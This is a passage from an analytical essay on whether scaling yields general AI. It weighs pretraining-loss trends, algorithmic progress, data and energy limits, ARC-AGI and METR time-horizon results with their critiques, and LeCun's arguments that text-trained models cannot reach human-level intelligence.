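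The timing fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the institute's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's models sped up at first. Anthropic's pace doubled in a similar way in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. If so, each company got one large boost from a new kind of training, and progress across the industry may not keep accelerating.

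The wider meaning of "scaling" makes the hypothesis harder to refute. In 2020 a sceptic could have tested it by training a much larger model on more text and looking for general intelligence. If that model disappoints today, a supporter can point to reinforcement learning, then to longer reasoning, more tools and better data, all of which can count as "incremental improvements". Sutskever distinguished scaling from research more sharply in 2025, when he said that the "age of scaling" was giving way to an "age of research", but many of his former colleagues would call much of the new research scaling.

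Supporters can fairly reply that the hypothesis was always about general methods that improve with compute, and that a model trying out lines of reasoning resembles the search that Sutton recommended in 2019. Researchers have also measured how performance improves with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the wider claim has some evidence behind it. But those measurements come mostly from domains where answers can be checked, and they give little reason to expect equal gains in management or nursing. To make the hypothesis testable again, supporters would have to name the training methods, the amount of compute and the work the resulting system should be able to do. If the system then couldn't do that work, the failure would count against the hypothesis even if somebody had a new method to try next.

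### Faster pretraining in 2026

Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

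Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working and only attracted less attention than reinforcement learning. That seems right, and it counts against anyone who said in 2024 or 2025 that models would stop getting better at prediction. But the figures don't test the scaling laws, because OpenAI plotted loss against the date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from bigger runs and how much from better methods. The test set also comes from OpenAI's own code, so adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without making a model better at much else.

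The measurement has other weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The result also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. If one model treats a word as a single token and has a loss of 2 on it, another that splits the word in two and predicts it equally well has an average loss of 1 per token. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic's models look better than they are, as Davidmanheim points out.

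### Algorithms and compute

The companies' recent statements suggest that better methods now matter at least as much as larger training runs. Jared Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have usually been too high. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The 700-billion-weight model in the example above would take about 6 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the 2026 models.

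*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates the rate of algorithmic progress. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the paper uses the overlaps between tests to put models and benchmarks on one scale. It then estimates how much less compute later models needed to reach a given level of ability. Genewein and colleagues report this estimate as about a sixfold reduction each year, though they themselves use older estimates of a threefold reduction. Together with the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs, the sixfold rate would multiply effective compute by 24 a year, and algorithms would account for about 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With the threefold rate, their share is 44%. Kaplan's word "dominated" is therefore stronger than these industry-wide averages support, though Anthropic may have relied on better methods more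 than its rivals.

The effects of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help only in large training runs. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. An estimate made at the larger scale would credit the algorithm with the whole fourfold gain, although the gain also depended on compute.

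Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling the research labour speeds it up by 46%. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. The exponents are assumed, but the need for compute to test algorithms helps explain why Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource".

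The importance of algorithms is mixed evidence for the scaling hypothesis. A developer who had kept the methods of 2020 and only bought more chips would be far behind today, so scale alone was not enough to produce the models of 2026. But the hypothesis allows for incremental improvements, and most of the known gains have been small changes to the same basic method. The hypothesis would be much weaker if progress came to depend on an idea that researchers could not reach through such changes.

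### Limits on data and energy

The formula for the loss shows why data could become a bottleneck. With training text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would still have a loss of 1.85, because only the size term would disappear. Increasing both the weights and the text tenfold would lower the loss to 1.81.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per weight, a training run that used all of it once would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, 270 times the 10^26 that Kaplan mentions. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will grow from 10^26 operations to that size in about four years. Many developers use more than 20 tokens per weight because a smaller model trained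 for longer is cheaper to run, so they would run out of text at a lower level of compute.

Developers can stretch the supply of text by reusing it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, although the benefit fades with further repetition. Genewein and colleagues think that models may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate themselves, through reinforcement learning and by acting in simulations or the real world. This is easiest in domains where a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones. In other domains, a model that trains on its own output may learn its own mistakes.

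Energy is a different kind of limit, because developers can buy more of it but cannot get it quickly in one place. On chips that were standard in 2023, a training run of 10^26 operations would use very roughly 100 gigawatt-hours. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, nearly 5,000 times as much. The run that used up all the public text would take about 27 terawatt-hours on the same chips. Spread over a year, that is three gigawatts of continuous power, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less energy.

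The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency sees delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as the main constraints on growth. Electricity use would double over five years, far slower than training compute, which grows fourfold each year. Companies can make up some of the difference by using more efficient chips and devoting a larger share of their power to training, but that share can't grow indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could still grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, but consider it equally possible that current methods will have reached their natural limits by then.

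## What benchmarks and long tasks show

A falling loss shows little about what a model can do, so researchers also test ability directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In the past two years, models have gone from near zero to near perfect on several benchmarks meant to resist scaling. They do much worse on work that was not designed as a test.

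### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with training data. A program that has played ten million games of chess may beat a person who has played a thousand, but the person got far more out of each game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

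intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty of generalising is the part of the solution that the training examples do not supply. Suppose two systems start with 10 units of prior knowledge and reach the same skill at a task. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Adding prior knowledge to experience gives denominators of 20 and 1,000, so the faster learner counts as fifty times as intelligent on that task. In the full theory, the units come from the length of the shortest computer program that would do the job, which no general procedure can calculate.

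Chollet's practical substitute is a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The puzzles rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and each comes with just a few examples, so extra knowledge shouldn't help much. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. In one puzzle, green lines cross a black background and some form closed loops. In each "after" grid, the black squares inside the loops have turned yellow and nothing else has changed. The solver then gets a new, larger "before" grid, in which some loops have gaps, and has to produce the "after" grid with every square correct.

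Most people find the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy, but for years language models could solve almost none of them. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allow.

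ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle or makes a rule depend on context. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the grids with the unexplained interactive environments described earlier. It scores systems on how many moves they take compared with people, so a model that completes a level only after many wasted moves earns little credit.

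| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
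| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The November figures come from Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was slow at first. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached only 24% on the private puzzles, as Aguilera Briones notes, although the competition limited how much compute entrants could use.

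These scores have made some arguments about what neural networks cannot do out of date. In March 2026, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, cited the "persistent difficulty" of large neural models on ARC as support for their view that the failure is architectural and that scale will not fix it. Models overcame that difficulty within a few months. The paper accepts that a network can solve such problems with added techniques, such as writing out its reasoning, but compares these to the patches that Ptolemy's followers added to his astronomy. Its main claim is that nothing in the design guarantees success. That may be right, but a model can succeed without such a guarantee, so the argument no longer helps predict which tests a model will fail.

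Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of what Chollet set out to test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the original puzzles, which models have nearly mastered, to test whether a model that draws the right grid has learned the rule well enough to apply it to closely related problems. A person who fills in the green loops correctly could presumably also draw a new example of the rule or spot a grid that breaks it. If a model can't, its correct answer is weaker evidence of the same understanding.

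### One model with two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The weights were the same in both cases, so the missing 30 points cannot be due to problems the network is unable to solve. GPT-6 Astra's adapter preserved the model's notes, which are repeatedly lost in the standard setup.

Whether the adapted score is fair depends on what someone wants to know. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, points out that if OpenAI's own products normally preserve reasoning between steps, testing the model that way reflects real use. But it objects that OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra set the 99.9% beside scores from older models tested under less favourable conditions. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by nearly nine points, but these figures don't show how Claude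 Fable 5.2 would do with an adapter of its own.

The adapted result matters more to the dispute over current architectures. The adapter stores and shortens text, and a general memory aid like this fits easily within what supporters of scaling mean by an incremental improvement. If reaching 100% had required software with the games' rules built in, the programmers would deserve the credit. A critic can still fairly say that people had to notice the network's memory problem and fix it. Someone might have to find the right fix again for an unfamiliar job.

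### Measuring tasks by human time

While ARC tests how a system handles small, unfamiliar problems, METR's time horizon measures how much ordinary technical work an AI agent can do before it fails. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making trading-strategy tests run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on timed attempts at most of the tasks, and the length of each of these tasks is the average time of the successful attempts. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

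Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each agent, Kwa's team fitted an S-shaped curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, and the agent usually finishes a task of that length several times faster than a person.

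GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Between those dates, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A model that succeeds half the time is not very reliable, and horizons for higher success rates are much shorter. The 80% horizon is between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon. If it is a fifth, a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of tasks that take a person 2.4 hours and about 35% of those that take 24 hours. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of three and a half minutes. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, which METR (2026) says would be hard because it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its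 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

A 50% success rate can also give the wrong picture of how models fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the reliable third could confidently use the model for them, but would otherwise have to check everything.

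### The latest horizon and the end of the scale

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and called her forecast much too conservative. But the confidence interval for the new figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart.

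In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of long ones from 14 to 31. Even with the larger suite, METR warned when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The most recent well-publicised point estimate is therefore about 12 hours, and the leading models of December 2026 are probably well beyond it, by an unknown amount.

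The doubling time has also shortened. The 2025 study found a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. A time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would need 3.8 doublings to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. That would happen in the spring of 2028 if each doubling took seven months, and in about May 2027 if each took four.

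### Criticisms of the time horizon

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who called the graph "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The graph's influence has attracted many critics, some of whom have rerun the analysis.

Human time may be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions two awkward cases for the method: simple spatial problems, and tasks that would take a person an extremely long time but an AI very little. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore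 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress since GPT-4, which had a horizon of four minutes, came from crossing this range, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes a doubling harder to interpret.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's value instead. It also counts only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are because the average leaves out people who gave up after a long struggle. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another,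 would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If growth continues at the original rate, an error of that size in the horizons would shift a forecast by only about eight months, so the trend is more useful than any single horizon. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

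A larger problem is that the tasks are tidier than most work. The people METR timed had the same instructions as the AI and no previous knowledge of the project. When METR tried some of its own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the code. Agents also did worse on tasks that Kwa and colleagues rated as "messier", such as those with changing surroundings or unclear feedback. But they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that messiness mostly delays progress rather than stopping it, although even the messiest tasks in the suite could be marked by a program.

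Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is the same improvement as going from 10 hours to 20, half as much, or ten times as much. On this view, the exponential curve shows how task lengths grow, not how intelligence does. The objection seems right, but it matters less for predicting when AI will be able to do a week's programming than for judging whether AI is getting smarter at a steady rate.

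### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines multiple benchmarks so that it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. It uses the method described earlier, which relies on overlaps between tests to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score is σ(a × (C − D)), where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high C even if it was never tested on the easy ones. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

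In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the same month. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that would have added only two or three points from September to November. A single gap between releases is weak evidence of a faster trend, but the record also rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 a year.

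The index is harder to game than one test because a developer would have to train for dozens of benchmarks at once. However, a score of 174 has no meaning outside the scale and doesn't show whether a model could run a payroll department. An average of benchmarks also keeps any bias they share, such as overrepresenting questions with checkable answers. The top two models on the index are the two that fell short of the employee standard in Hong's tests.

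### What happens on real research tasks

OpenAI has published figures on how well its agents do work that its staff wanted done. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run means comparing numbers with their expected values, while serving code has to work inside a large existing system, where a change that looks correct can still break another part.

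Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict the popular forecasts. Naam compares the 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times the Google figure of about 9 minutes.

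This is the best evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do at work, but part of the gap may exist because some of the jobs employees hand over are impossible, as Naam's critics suggested. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, that would make the 80% horizon a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth. This would explain a fivefold gap but not one of 33 or more. Impossible tasks are also relevant to measuring ability at work, since a good employee would say that the job could not be done.

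The rate of improvement is harder to dismiss. If success rates fall as steeply with task length at OpenAI as in METR's tests, a rise from 23% to 46% means that the 50% horizon more than tripled in seven months. That is a doubling about every four months, which matches the recent benchmark trend. Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Both could be true if models are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. The tasks may also have become harder, because people tend to give agents harder work as they see them improve, and that would hide some of the progress.

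METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that depend on judgement. The rest of the title is that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas the best models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Nobody can yet fit a trend to this kind of work, because people grade it by hand and there are so few grades.

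### Contamination, training for the test and what tests leave out

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented it across widely used benchmarks, and that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models score near the maximum. The usual defence is to keep some questions secret, as ARC Prize does. Contamination gives good reason to distrust a high score on an old public test, but it cannot explain proofs of previously unproved conjectures.

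Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only a handful of tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of such tasks were public. A company could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon considerably by training it on similar contests. For ARC, a company could train its model on millions of generated coloured-grid puzzles. By Chollet's definition, the skill gained this way would come from experience rather than intelligence, so the score would exaggerate the model's intelligence even if every test puzzle were new to it. The leading companies have not made public how much of this they have done.

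Supporters of scaling can reply that AI systems kept beating tests designed to resist them. Chollet built ARC to defeat memorisation, and ARC-AGI-2 was a response to systems that had beaten the original with large amounts of compute. ARC-AGI-3 changed the format completely, so practice on grids should have helped less, yet the best standard score rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. This is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks can only repeat patterns from their training data. It is weaker evidence for scaling in the 2020 sense, because four years of larger pretraining runs had raised the score on the original puzzles by only five points. The big gains came with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

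Success on ARC may also be weak evidence of abilities that ARC does not require. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition of intelligence tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure a talent for those puzzles. Bakshi lists 23 things that general intelligence might require, some drawn from law and economics, such as coordinating with agents whose goals conflict. Critics who say benchmarks miss something can always name another missing ability after each success. Bakshi guards against this by making five predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks and a result that would prove it wrong.

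Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, and no model has yet matched them on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra has matched them with its adapter, so applying Chollet's criterion to the model and adapter together would require a new test.

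## The argument that text is not enough

Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI are still common once physical objects are involved. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, gave some examples in a conference talk in September 2026, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* prints in Chinese. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load the dishwasher the first time anyone asks. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun thinks larger language models will never lead to machines that learn like this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

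1. Human-level intelligence requires predicting what will happen in the physical world, including the results of one's own actions, and using those predictions to plan.
2. Text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn this from text alone.
3. A model that produces its answer one token at a time cannot reason or plan reliably, because its mistakes build up.
4. Training the same kind of model on video doesn't help, because nobody can predict a video in full detail.
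5. Human-level AI therefore needs a model that learns an abstract representation of the world and plans with it.

The idea that thinking relies on a model of the world predates AI research. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. But Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in the same article that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. She adds that nobody knows whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence.

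Whether text is enough depends on the definition of general intelligence. A system that could not pick up a plate might still count as AGI under a definition based on economically valuable work, if most of that work is office work. LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence because he thinks people are specialists too. He would judge a machine by how quickly it learns new tasks and how many kinds it can learn.

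### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun supports his claim about text with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports. A typical large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes (trillions of bytes). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

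16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text will never be enough for human-level AI.

The result depends heavily on the assumed data rate, which LeCun has changed. In an earlier version, recorded by Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*, each of the two million nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second instead of one. That version also counted less text, so the child received 50 times as much data as the text contained. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 megabyte a second.

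| Rate for both eyes | Child's total by age four | Ratio to 60–90 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 58 terabytes | 0.6 to 1 |
| 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| 20 megabytes a second | 1,150 terabytes | 13 to 19 |

The current figure is reasonable. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, which comes to 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes.

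But the two amounts are now similar, which is weak support for LeCun's conclusion. If 115 terabytes are enough for a child to learn how objects behave, 90 terabytes are not obviously too few for a machine. His conclusion also depends on vision containing information that text leaves out, and counting bytes can't establish that. A recording of television static, for example, can contain a huge amount of data, but a child would learn nothing from watching it.

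Most of what people see is also repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Text is repetitive too. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, a token takes about 2.8 bits instead of 24, so a good model can compress text to about an eighth of its size. Nobody knows how far a good model could compress four years of vision. LeCun replies, in the post that Le copied, that redundancy makes video good to learn from, since a system can learn to predict one part of its input from another only if the parts are related. That is a good reason to use video, but it doesn't show that text is inadequate.

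Text also contains conclusions that people took centuries to reach. A physics textbook might take up one megabyte, which is half a second of vision on LeCun's figures, but nobody could work out the laws of motion from half a second of looking. LeCun's best point is about what people leave out of text rather than how much they write, since few people have ever written down how they shift their grip on a wet plate.

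People born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they reason, learn languages and find their way around. By a common estimate, touch carries data at about a tenth the rate of vision, which would give a blind four-year-old around 12 terabytes, far less than a language model is trained on. The amount of data therefore can't be what makes children intelligent. LeCun can still point out that blind children act on the world and feel the results, unlike a model trained only on text.

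Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. That is far less than 115 terabytes, but enough to build a brain that learns efficiently. LeCun's chart of infant development shows babies following faces almost from birth. A neural network starts with random weights, so training it on a child's visual experience might not produce a child's understanding.

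The difference in efficiency is clearest in language. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates, very generously, that a child hears 105 million words by the age of four. A language model is trained on about 200,000 times as many tokens. Sight, touch and evolved brain structure might each explain part of the difference, but we can't tell from LeCun's calculation how much each contributes.

### How much of the visual world is in text

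LeCun's own recent research suggests that text contains a good deal of visual information. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) compared models trained only on text with models trained only on images, using 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they listed the ten others most similar to it according to the vision model, and for each caption, the ten most similar according to the text model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. The text-only model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.154, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

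A much smaller text model, with 109 million weights, scored 0.184. Balestriero and LeCun trained it on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, and taught it to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene. On the same texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training examples to reach a given score. The experiment supports LeCun's view that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn about the world, but counts against the view that the information isn't in the text. An overlap of 18% is still low, and knowing which pictures look alike is a small part of knowing how objects behave.

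The paper also proves that, under idealised conditions, models trained separately on text and images learn the same representation, up to a rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes the proof. If both descriptions in every pair describe exactly the same state of the world, training never connects one state with another, so nothing determines which states should end up close together. The measured scores don't depend on the proof.

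Few leading models now train on text alone. Most also learn from images, and some from audio and video. Video is plentiful. People upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, which adds up to a child's 16,000 waking hours in about half an hour.

Training on images has not given these models a secure grasp of physical objects. *PhysCount* (2026) tests whether they count physical things or appearances, for example whether they count a cup and its reflection as one cup or two. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 36 overall and Mistral Small 4 scored 6. Both are among their makers' smaller models, so stronger ones may do better. Even if critics are right that text alone is not enough, that does not show that language models also trained on images would fail. LeCun bases that claim on his arguments about how the models produce their output.

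### Whether small mistakes build up

In talks from 2023, LeCun argued that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the errors are independent, then

probability that n tokens contain no error = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being free of errors. That chance falls to about 0.004% for 1,000 tokens and is effectively zero for 10,000.

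The arithmetic is correct, but the formula treats every error as permanent. Suppose instead that the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 10% chance per token of finding and fixing the mistake. In the long run, it is correct 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, whether it writes a thousand tokens or a million. If the chance of fixing the mistake is only 0.1% per token, the figure falls to 9%. Reliability over long answers therefore depends on how well a model can find and fix its mistakes as well as on how often it makes them.

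Reasoning models have since provided a direct test of this, because they often write more than 10,000 tokens before answering. If LeCun's formula described them, they would almost never be right. But OpenAI's o1 became more accurate the longer it reasoned. When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning in 2025, the model's chains of reasoning grew longer and it began going back to check earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. Its score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

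Errors still matter because an agent that misunderstands its instructions can work in the wrong direction for hours. But the rapid growth in METR's time horizons suggests that writing one token at a time does not impose a fixed error rate.

In his September talk, LeCun makes a narrower objection: the network does no reasoning while it produces a single token, so developers compensate by having it write many more tokens than the answer needs. This may well be wasteful, but it can still reach the right answer, which LeCun originally argued it couldn't do.

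### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a video frame. In the version for robots, a network called the encoder turns the current frame into an embedding, z_t. A second network, the predictor, takes z_t and an action, a_t, such as a movement of the robot's arm, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. The encoder then processes the frame that really came next, and the training program reduces the difference:

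loss = |predicted z_(t+1) − actual z_(t+1)|² + penalty

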